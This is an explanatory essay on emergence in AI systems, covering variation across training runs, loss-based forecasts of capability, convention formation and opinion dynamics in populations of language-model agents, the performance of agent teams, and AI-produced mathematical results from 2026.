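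Zhao and colleagues looked for this pattern by training small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and testing them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each answer backwards and received hints that marked the position of each digit, which earlier work had shown to help with longer sums. They trained 200 copies at each size and varied the number of layers and their width separately.

At the smallest sizes, every run failed on the longer numbers. Successful runs appeared abruptly once a model had three layers, or once each layer had two attention heads. Beyond those sizes, the share of runs that scored above 20% grew gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. The most common score stayed low up to a larger size and then jumped. A study with one run per size would probably show that later jump and overestimate how large a model must be to learn the task.

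The team then replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one. For each sum, they took the highest loss on any single token of the answer. This score changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, so it can't create a jump. The runs still fell into two groups.

Larger language models showed a similar split. Zhao and colleagues gave new random weights to the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They made 80 copies this way and trained each on a mixture of news text and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

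| Model and share of exam questions in training | Result over 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights, 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 0.5 billion weights, 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion weights, more than 20% | All runs at about 25% or more |
| 1.5 billion weights, 10% | All runs at about 25% or more |

Guessing gives 25%, so the runs near 0% had not learned to answer with one of the four letters. Much of the sudden ability here is therefore learning the answer format, and only the part of a score above 25% reflects any knowledge. The runs also split into two groups in their loss on the exam questions, and in a statistical test the probability of such a pattern arising from a single group was below 0.1%. But loss on the training text varied smoothly from run to run, with no sign of two groups.

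A third task was to turn statements into questions. To turn "The dog that can't swim can run" into a question, an English speaker moves the main verb's "can" to the front. A model could instead learn to move the first auxiliary, which would give "Can't the dog that swim can run?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules, but other sentences in the data favoured one or the other. When 90% of those other sentences favoured the right rule, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule perfectly. Even when all the other sentences favoured the right rule, some runs learned the wrong one.

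Two six-layer models with the same design and the same data had equal depth, freedom and variety, but one learned the general rule and the other learned a shortcut. This casts doubt on the claim that the conjecture's ingredients are sufficient. The ingredients could still make new behaviour likely, but researchers can test that weaker claim only by counting successes over many runs. The successful runs may differ from the others in the attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues found behind sudden gains in small models, but Zhao and colleagues did not examine those patterns.

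The account is well supported for the tasks studied but less certain for leading models, because nobody trains hundreds of copies of those. Resetting the top of a trained Qwen model is only a partial substitute for training from scratch, because the model keeps most of what it learned.

### What small models can predict

If chance and metrics explain many of the surprises, a researcher might hope to forecast a large model from small ones. For loss this often works. The usual scaling law is the formula for looped models without its loop term:

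L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N counts all the weights and D, as before, the training tokens. Researchers estimate the constants from a series of training runs.

Such estimates were reputed to be unreliable for models with fewer than about 100 million weights. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, traced this mainly to settings such as the learning rate, the step size in gradient descent. They fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested it on one with 268 million. The law was not visible when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, was visible but imprecise with 64, and was accurate with 256.

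Small models need this much care because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. This could distort reports of sudden abilities. A team that tries only a handful of settings at every size is less likely to find good ones for its small models than for its large ones, and may mistake the resulting difference in performance for an effect of scale.

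Abilities are harder to forecast than loss. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. They also rely on a finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their size and design differ. Researchers can therefore use one model's abilities at a given loss to predict another's at that loss, but only if some model has already reached it.

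OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity (average loss per token) of the company's models on a sample of its own code that they had not trained on. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. He expects more abilities to appear at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

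If the figures use natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the model's average uncertainty falls from the equivalent of choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens to choosing between 2.1. Most tokens in a program are easy to predict, so the average can change very little even when predictions at a few hard places improve a great deal.

The pace of improvement was also hard to foresee. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out a model the company uses only internally. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Extending the old trend by nine months would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02, whereas the new trend gives a fall of about 0.12.

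The break doesn't show that the scaling law failed. The law relates loss to weights and data, whereas this trend tracks loss over time, and OpenAI's post doesn't give the models' sizes or the amount of text they were trained on. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work. Part of the acceleration could also come from how loss was measured. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, notes that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens after GPT-4, which can alter the loss per token. He doubts that the whole shape of the curve is an artefact, but he also asks how much of the link between loss and mathematical ability is causal, since nearly everything about these models improves over time.

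### The same loss with different abilities

Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains why in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to OpenAI published in December 2026. Loss measures a model after its first stage of training, on text. Kaplan agrees that it can forecast how strong the model is at that point, but it doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

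The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The models are scored on Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI created to put models' capabilities on a single scale.

| Model | Loss after training on text | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
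| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but the third-highest score. Across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, the score rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss. These figures are consistent with the finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities, because that finding is about models straight after their training on text.

Both o1 and o3 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but their scores aren't clear evidence for recursion through written steps. OpenAI says that written reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its loss. But Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning, which taught the model what to do with the written steps. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that, within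 a few months, developers across the industry gave models more computation for each answer, used more reinforcement learning and had them write out their reasoning. Progress sped up around then on some measures, but not on a test that allows five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Because the three changes came so close together, comparing released models can't show which mattered most.

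The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke its trend but two capability indices did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has hypothesised that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, the benefit of writing more steps depends on the model.

### Why scale is weak evidence for the conjecture

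A larger model usually differs from a smaller one in several ways at once, by design. Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, and the standard advice is to increase both at the same rate. A developer with ten times the computation would therefore use about 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as much text. The extra weights typically go into both more layers and wider ones, and the extra text usually covers more subjects and kinds of task. If the larger model has a new ability, each of these changes is a possible cause.

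Scale is also a poor fit for the conjecture's first ingredient, because the extra layers of an ordinary transformer don't repeat a rule. Written reasoning does repeat a rule, but a larger model may use it better only because each step is more reliable.

Zhao and colleagues varied depth and width separately, which revealed effects that a single number for size can hide. In another of their tasks, models learned to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to produce sequences of 60. One-layer models of every width were nearly perfect on the familiar lengths but failed on the longer sequences in all runs. With four layers, increasing the width first lowered the average score and then raised it. The successful runs kept improving with width, so the average dropped because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

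Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated two other sources of progress, newer text and newer model designs. They trained many combinations of published designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, such as an old design on new text, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Newer text improved performance as much as using 12.0 times the computation, and newer designs as much as using 3.7 times. Adding the two effects, with no allowance for interaction between them, explained 88% of the variation in scores.

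If two ingredients are each necessary, improving one should achieve little until the other is in place. Patel and Han found hardly any such dependence between text and model design. This is only indirect evidence about the conjecture, because their oldest model already had many layers and learned its own representations, and their oldest text was already varied. Their "better data" also included stricter filtering, which can reduce variety. The models were also small, and Patel and Han suspect that text quality matters less for large ones.

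### An experiment that would separate the ingredients

The same method would work for the conjecture's own ingredients. Researchers could give each of them two settings:

- Recursion: a block of layers runs once or eight times.
- Freedom: the network passes its vectors on in full, or has to round them to a fixed list of codes between blocks.
- Variety: the training examples come from a few tasks or from thousands, with the same total number of examples.

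That makes eight versions of the model. The researchers would train each version many times and count the runs in which it learns a rule that works on a new kind of problem. The figures below are invented to show what two readings of the conjecture might predict.

| Ingredients at the high setting | Successful runs if each one adds 20 points | Successful runs if all three are necessary |
|---|---|---|
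| None | 10% | 0% |
| Any one | 30% | 0% |
| Any two | 50% | 0% |
| All three | 70% | 70% |

The two readings hardly differ in the top and bottom rows, which are roughly what an ordinary scaling study compares, so the middle rows are needed to tell them apart. Sufficiency requires the bottom row to be close to 100%, and to stay there when researchers change the network's design or the rule it has to learn. The researchers would also have to fix all the settings in advance.

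Some confounding would remain. Running a block eight times takes more computation than running it once, so the looped model should be compared with two single-pass models, one with as many weights and one that performs as much computation. Spreading a fixed number of examples over thousands of tasks leaves fewer for each, so the researchers would have to check that longer training on a few tasks doesn't bring the same benefit. To support the claim that each ingredient is necessary, they would also have to show that a larger network can't make up for a missing one.

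The experiment is practical with small models. With 200 runs per version, the margin of error on a success rate is at most about 7 percentage points. If each version also needs 256 trial runs to find good settings, as in Lourie and colleagues' study, the eight versions take 3,648 runs. An ordinary model with 4 million weights trains in under an hour on one graphics processor, so 100 processors could finish in roughly a day and a half, or longer with the looped versions and the extra controls. The task would have to be simple enough for such a small network to learn, because if none of the eight versions could learn the rule, every success rate would be zero.

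## Collective behaviour in populations of agents

When language-model agents respond to one another, one agent's choice enters other agents' memories and affects what they choose next, so the recursion involves the whole population. Most experiments use very simple tasks so researchers can follow every choice and compare the results with those of agents that follow a few fixed rules.

### The naming game

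In the naming game, a program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each chooses a word from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose points otherwise. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, gave this game to language models, using single letters as the words and scoring 100 points for a match and −50 for a mismatch. Each agent's prompt listed both players' choices and the points from its last five rounds. It described a game between two players and never mentioned a larger group, and agents earned no points for agreement across the group.

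The table shows four agents, A to D, that run on Llama 3.1 and choose Q or M. The sequence is invented, but the researchers measured the percentages, which show how often the model makes each choice with that memory.

| Pairing | Choices | Reason | Points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: Q, B: M | Neither has a memory, so each letter is about equally likely | −50 |
| 2 | C: M, D: M | The same | +100 |
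| 3 | A: M, C: M | A switches after a failure (95%), C repeats a success (99%) | +100 |
| 4 | B: Q, D: M | B switches after a failure (over 99%), D repeats a success (99%) | −50 |
| 5 | A: M, B: M | A repeats a success (nearly 100%), B has failed with both letters and picks M (85%) | +100 |

M is ahead, but the agreement isn't stable yet. D's last attempt with M failed, so it will probably try Q next (84%). As the game goes on, the more common letter produces more matches, and agents tend to repeat letters that matched.

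With all four models tested, groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters settled on a single letter. With three of the models, this took at most 15 population rounds, and an agent averages only one or two turns per round. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from 26 letters also reached agreement.

### A bias that no single agent has

Some letters won far more often than others, even though all were equally good. In a few cases, individual agents already had a preference. When the whole alphabet was available, for example, most agents started with A. But when the choice was between Q and M, the groups favoured M even though none of the four models showed a statistically detectable preference on its first move.

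B's memory before the last pairing helps explain this. B had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, and an agent with that memory picks M 85% of the time. An agent with the opposite memory picks Q only 45% of the time, whereas it would do so 85% of the time if the model treated the letters alike. Averaged over the likely memories, the chance of choosing M is 51% on the first move, 49% on the second and 56% on the third. After that, M appears in more matches and its lead grows.

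Flint Ashery and colleagues also added committed agents, which always play the other letter, to groups that had already agreed. With enough of them, the whole group switched. The share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2. Experiments with people suggest about 25%. M was harder to overturn than Q, and Llama 3.1 groups that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

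### What agents with simple rules can do

A group can form a convention without language models. In the minimal naming game, a model from 2006, each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker says a word from its list. If the word is also on the hearer's list, both agents delete all their other words. Otherwise, the hearer adds it. Groups of these agents also agree on one word, and their success rate rises much as it does in the language-model groups. But unless a programmer gives the agents a preference, every word is equally likely to become the convention.

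Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the language models may simply be reproducing published research. They showed 14 models the rules of the game and asked them about it. Most recognised a coordination game and knew that a player should repeat a successful choice, and many also predicted that all the players would eventually agree. Barrie and Törnberg add that the simulation's code deletes an agent's other words after a match, which makes later matches more likely.

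Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, report that every model they asked answered that it was playing a single opponent. If agents stuck to their first success, different pairs would keep different letters and the group would never agree. Deleting words also affects all letters equally, so it can't explain a preference for M.

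The reply is convincing about the bias, since the agents could not have learned to prefer M from any publication, but it is less convincing about the agreement itself. Language models learn much human knowledge during training, and two familiar habits, repeating what worked and copying a partner after a failure, can account for much of how a convention forms.

*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) tested which of two simple rules better describes the agents' choices: fictitious play, which favours the letter that partners have played most often in recent rounds, or reinforcement learning, which favours the letter that has earned the agent the most points on average. Fictitious play fitted better at every memory length. The choices also depended little on the model. The experiment used Gemini 2.0 Flash, and when the researchers gave 240 of its agents'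 histories to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, the two models made the same choice as the Gemini agents in 95.4% and 94.2% of cases respectively.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) replaced the language model with a table. With two words and a memory of up to five rounds, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024). The researchers recorded the model's probability of choosing each word for every memory, then let simulated agents look up their choices. Groups of these agents behaved very much like groups of real language models. For this game, then, a language model amounts to a table like an elementary automaton's, but with 1,365 entries instead of eight, and with probabilities that come from the model's training instead of 0s and 1s.

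### Group size, memory and network shape

Simulating large groups with the tables took little computation. Flint and colleagues used 11 pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", and tables from four models. Small groups could settle on either word, but larger ones increasingly favoured one of them, and beyond a certain size every group that agreed chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more preferred "gay".

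The minimal naming game could not reliably predict these results, even when its agents had a fixed preference for one word. Its predictions were closest for Microsoft's Phi-4, but were still far off for five of the 11 pairs. A fixed preference cannot represent a language model's preference, which changes with its memory.

For very large groups, Flint and colleagues could do without simulation. Let x_k be the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. Then

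dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

The first term counts agents that leave memory k, and the sum counts those that arrive at it. In a very large group, random differences between agents average out, so the equation shows which word will win from a given start.

In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) tested five models in groups of ten agents choosing among ten made-up labels, with and without memory of earlier rounds. None of the 45 groups without memory ended in agreement, while all 90 groups that remembered three or ten rounds agreed at least briefly. Memory was necessary here, as expected, because without it no choice can depend on an earlier one, so there is no recursion. Longer memory did not always help. With the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, five of nine groups ended in agreement with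 three rounds of memory, but only one of nine did with ten.

The effect of memory also depends on which agents can meet. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran 432 games on networks of 16 agents, each with three fixed neighbours. Extending the memory from two rounds to ten raised the time to settle from 419 pairings to 615 in decentralised networks, but cut it from 926 to 190 in centralised networks with tight clusters. However, the clustered groups usually settled into a stable disagreement, with several letters still in use.

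In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the lookup-table agents on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Agreement took up to 12 times longer when each agent had only four neighbours. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs in every network. One exception was GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he". When every agent could meet every other, "she" won all runs with 5,000 agents or more. When each agent had four neighbours, "he" won 95% of runs with 10,000 agents and all runs with 100,000.

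The network matters much more when committed agents try to overturn a convention. Passaro and colleagues used a network in which a few agents, the hubs, have many more neighbours than the rest. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention was 3% when they were hubs, 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they had the fewest neighbours.

### Forecasts based on the physics of magnets

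Physicists describe a magnet as a collection of atoms that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. The same mathematics can describe agents that answer yes or no. Let m be the share of agents that say yes minus the share that say no. In the simplest version, an agent next says yes with probability (1 + tanh(βm))/2, where β is how strongly it tends to follow the majority. The average new value of m is then tanh(βm).

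Suppose 55% of agents say yes, so m is 0.1. If β is 0.8, the next value of m is about 0.08, and the majority gradually disappears. If β is 1.5, the next values are about 0.15, 0.22 and 0.32, and m settles near 0.86, with 93% saying yes. Gradually raising β past 1 therefore moves the group from division to near-agreement.

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), some language models always reached full agreement in groups of 50 agents and others never did. How strongly agents followed the majority depended on group size, and each model had a critical size beyond which its agents could not agree. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that the same kind of curve fitted three newer models in groups of 20 to 500 agents, but their tendency to follow the majority stayed about the same or grew slightly with group size. A critical size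 may therefore not be a general feature.

In August 2026, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, applied these ideas to agents that exchange arguments. Each group had 32 agents, which answered a two-option mathematics question or judged a political statement. Over eight rounds they sent short messages to their neighbours, and their prompts marked each neighbour as friendly or unfriendly. The researchers simulated about 10,000 groups and fitted this rule:

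P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), where h = g + aF + bU

Here g is the agent's own leaning. F is the number of friendly neighbours who say yes minus the number who say no, and U is the same difference for unfriendly neighbours. The weights a and b measure how strongly each kind of neighbour influences the agent. For example, suppose g is −0.5, a is 0.4 and b is −0.1. If four friendly neighbours say yes and one says no, F is 3. If two unfriendly neighbours both say yes, U is 2. Then h is 0.5, and the agent says yes with a probability of 62%, although its own leaning is towards no.

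Most agents keep their opinion from one round to the next, so a forecast of no change would look accurate. The researchers therefore weighted changed and unchanged opinions equally, and did the same for yes and no opinions. On this measure, a forecast of no change scores 50%.

| Groups | Accuracy for the next round | Accuracy from the initial opinions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Four models, random networks | 75–86% | 61–77% |
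| GPT-4o-mini, kinds of network not used for fitting | 85–98% | 60–89% |
| 64 agents, half GPT-5.6-sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80–82% | 67–70% |

In the longer forecasts on mathematics questions, a simpler rule that used only the group's average opinion came within four points of the full rule for three of the four models, which makes the longer forecasts less impressive than they look. There is also a limit to how predictable one group can be, because when El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same agents, question and network, the runs often ended differently. Their rule was better at predicting how common each kind of outcome would be, with an average error of about three percentage points for mathematics and five for politics.

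Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, a study from November, made predictions from measurements of single agents. Each of 1,000 agents, based on a small Mistral model, decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of its contacts had shared it. The researchers first measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares when m of its k contacts have done so. An agent decides again each time another contact shares, so the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

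F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

If the first three values of f are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, F is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 69%. Baumann and Starnini used F and the shape of the network to calculate how far each post would spread. The results closely matched the full simulations, including how many initial sharers a post needed to spread widely, although two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

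This worked only because Baumann and Starnini measured how the number of contacts affected sharing. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but did so 20–94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. On the most uneven networks, using one average response for all agents gave a final share of sharers that was wrong by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points. Baumann and Starnini note that success is to be expected when agents have no memory and see only these numbers. They tested one model and four posts, and agents with memories or different instructions would need many more measurements.

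### Why a social mechanism can fail in a larger group

A law fitted to small groups may not hold in larger ones. In *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) split a mechanism's effect into two parts: the share of decisions it reaches and how much it changes each of those decisions. Ignoring interactions, the total effect is the product of these two parts for each route by which information travels, summed over all routes.

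In one rule-based society that relied on gossip, each agent that was cheated told four others. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions for which the agent had heard relevant gossip fell from 75% to 1.3%. If hearing gossip always lowered the chance of giving by 50 percentage points, its average effect across all decisions would shrink from 37.5 points to less than one, without any change in how agents respond. A public record kept the share of decisions made with relevant information near 93%.

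Wu and Xiao predicted that the population size at which gossip fails is proportional to the number of agents told multiplied by how long they remember. In their first experiment the relationship was much weaker, probably because agents could store only 20 reports and new reports replaced old ones. Results from a second design without this limit matched the prediction almost exactly. They also used their method to correctly predict all 20 values in a test on another team's software, but that software contained no randomness or language models, so the test mainly confirms their arithmetic.

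With language models, gossip led to ten punishments in a society of eight agents. In a society of 64, gossip reached none of 945 decisions. The effect of population size also depended on the prompt's wording. Agents told only that five others had complained about a partner reacted about the same however large the population was. When the prompt also gave the percentage, population size affected their reaction, since five agents are 12.5% of a population of 40 but 0.5% of 1,000. A rule-based agent would ignore the wording unless programmed to respond to it, so language models add a complication that the classic theories don't cover.

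### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a less controlled setting. Passaro and colleagues cite two analyses from early 2026 which found that hundreds of thousands of agents there form communities whose interactions are highly hierarchical. Activity is also very uneven. If the naming-game results carry over, a few well-connected agents could strongly influence the conventions there.

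The cause of this structure is much harder to identify. People set up the agents, choose their instructions and can tell them what to post. A community might come from interaction among agents, their owners' interests, or habits the models learned from human social media. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know each agent's instructions and which posts a person had asked for. They have this information in the naming game because they write every prompt themselves.

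### A simple law and new behaviour

The forecasts are good evidence for emergence in the physicist's sense of large-scale order. A researcher can predict how many agents will say yes from just their initial opinions, their leanings, the network and a few weights, without reading thousands of messages. The naming game also meets the condition that the parts lack the whole's property, because groups favour M although single agents start without a preference.

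However, a law that predicts a group's behaviour is not evidence that the behaviour is novel. The same mathematics works for magnets and lookup tables, which have no understanding of the task. The prompt also limits the possible outcomes, since a group that agrees on M has chosen one of the letters it was given. Larger groups were more predictable but no more inventive. Once everyone agrees and keeps choosing the same letter, further rounds produce no new behaviour.

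El and colleagues' mathematics groups come closer to solving a problem, because majorities switched from the wrong answer to the right one more often than the reverse. Agents with the correct answer also had more influence on their neighbours. But there were only two options, so some agents had usually chosen the correct answer from the start, and discussion spread it to others.

The law doesn't rule out novelty either, because it reduces each message to a yes or a no and so doesn't capture any new argument in the text. To find new behaviour, researchers have to examine what the agents write or build on tasks where the prompt doesn't list the possible answers.

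## New results from agent loops and teams

Mathematics and programming are good places to look for new behaviour from agents, because a prompt can state a problem without listing the possible answers, and a computer can often check the result. Agents have produced many results that were new to the world, the last of the three grades of novelty. It is much harder to tell whether repeated work by agents caused these results.

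### Proposing, testing and selecting

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for new constructions and algorithms by having language models rewrite a computer program again and again. One of its problems was the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. For coins on a table, the answer is six. In 11 dimensions nobody knows the answer, but mathematicians had found an arrangement of 592 balls. The search has six steps:

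1. A person writes a simple starting program and a checker. The checker runs a program, rejects its arrangement if any balls overlap, and otherwise counts them.
2. The system picks a program from its database, usually one with a high score, and puts it into a prompt along with a few others and their scores.
3. A language model proposes a change to the program's code.
4. The checker runs the changed program and scores it.
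5. The database stores the program and its score. It keeps several partly separate groups of programs, so that the descendants of one early success don't crowd out everything else.
6. The system goes back to step 2.

The language model's weights never change. The recursion happens in the database, where later proposals start from programs that earlier proposals produced. The checker prevents the gradual decline seen in model collapse.

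AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls and a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% and improved on it in about 20%.

Keeping partial successes can greatly reduce the number of proposals a search needs. Suppose a good program needs ten separate improvements, and each proposal has a 1% chance of making the next one. A system that keeps every improvement needs about 1,000 proposals on average, while one that has to make all ten in a single proposal needs about 100^10. This assumes that each improvement raises the score on its own. When two changes help only in combination, a search that always continues from the best program can get stuck, which is one reason to keep a variety of programs.

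DeepMind's researchers tested the loop by removing parts of it. In one version, every prompt contained the original program, so no proposal could build on an earlier one. This version did worse than the full system on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. So did a version that used only a small language model, and one whose prompts lacked background information about the problem. Iteration therefore helped, but so did a better model and the background information. None of the tests removed the separate groups of programs, so they don't show how much the variety of candidates contributed. They also don't show that iteration is necessary, because a stronger model might make several of the ten improvements in one proposal.

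### When a team beats a single agent

In AlphaEvolve, a fixed program controls the loop. Agents can also divide the work among themselves, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether this helps. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent: the agents work alone, and a program joins their answers together without checking them.
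- Centralised: a coordinator divides up the task and checks the agents' work.
- Decentralised: the agents discuss the task with one another.
- Hybrid: the agents have a coordinator and can also message each other directly.

The researchers ran all five arrangements on six benchmarks. They used nine models on four of the benchmarks and eight on the other two, for a total of 260 configurations. They kept prompts and tools the same throughout and gave each team the same total computing budget as a single agent. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score.

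| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
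| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Averaged over all the teams and tasks, the change was −0.3%, so teams were neither better nor worse overall. Whether a team helped depended on the structure of the task. In financial analysis, one agent could read a company's official filings while another looked at news and regulation and a third studied its operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could build a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting it. A centralised team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed doing.

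Teams also spend much of their effort on coordination. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, a decentralised team 26.1 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula for the number of turns T with n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. Because the exponent is well above 1, doubling the size of a large team multiplies the turns by about 3.3. With a fixed token budget, more turns mean fewer tokens per turn. The average budget was 4,800 tokens, or about 670 per turn for a single agent and 110 for a hybrid team.

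The exponent is less general than it looks. Kim and colleagues fitted it to averages for arrangements that differ in how the agents communicate as well as in how many there are. With three agents, for example, independent teams averaged 11.4 turns and decentralised teams 26.1. The figures for six and ten agents are extrapolations, although a separate test on web research used teams of up to nine. In that test, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents did best with seven members.

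The study's most robust finding is that teams help less when a single agent already does well. Kim and colleagues put the threshold at a single-agent score of about 45%. This is only a rough guide, because decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent that scored 62.9% on office tasks. Their full formula for predicting scores is not very precise either. With 20 parameters, it explained 37% of the variation in scores among configurations left out of the fitting, while a four-parameter version based on the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents explained 36%. The full formula was better at ranking the arrangements, and picked the best one for 87% of the configurations left out.

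Adding agents also uses more tokens. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, which they call the optimum. But total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so the eight-agent teams still used more than a single agent. To justify the extra tokens, a larger team would have to produce better software or finish sooner, and token counts don't measure either.

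Much larger teams can complete a project when it splits easily into parts and the budget is large. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to write a working operating system from an empty folder, including drivers, permanent file storage and a login screen. The strongest models in Kim and colleagues' study date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at coordination. But there was no single-agent run for comparison, and programmers have written many operating systems before, so the project is better evidence that agents can sustain long work than that they can produce something new.

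### The mathematics of 2026

Open mathematical problems are a much better test of novelty, since nobody has published a solution for a model to recall. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Most attempts started from a single prompt that told the model to solve the problem in full even if it was open.

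According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. For 42% there is a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One of the checked proofs shows that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and mathematicians could previously exclude them only from a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. Another paper showed that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions.

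djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, puts the year in historical perspective by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. It implies the October result about zeros and goes much further.

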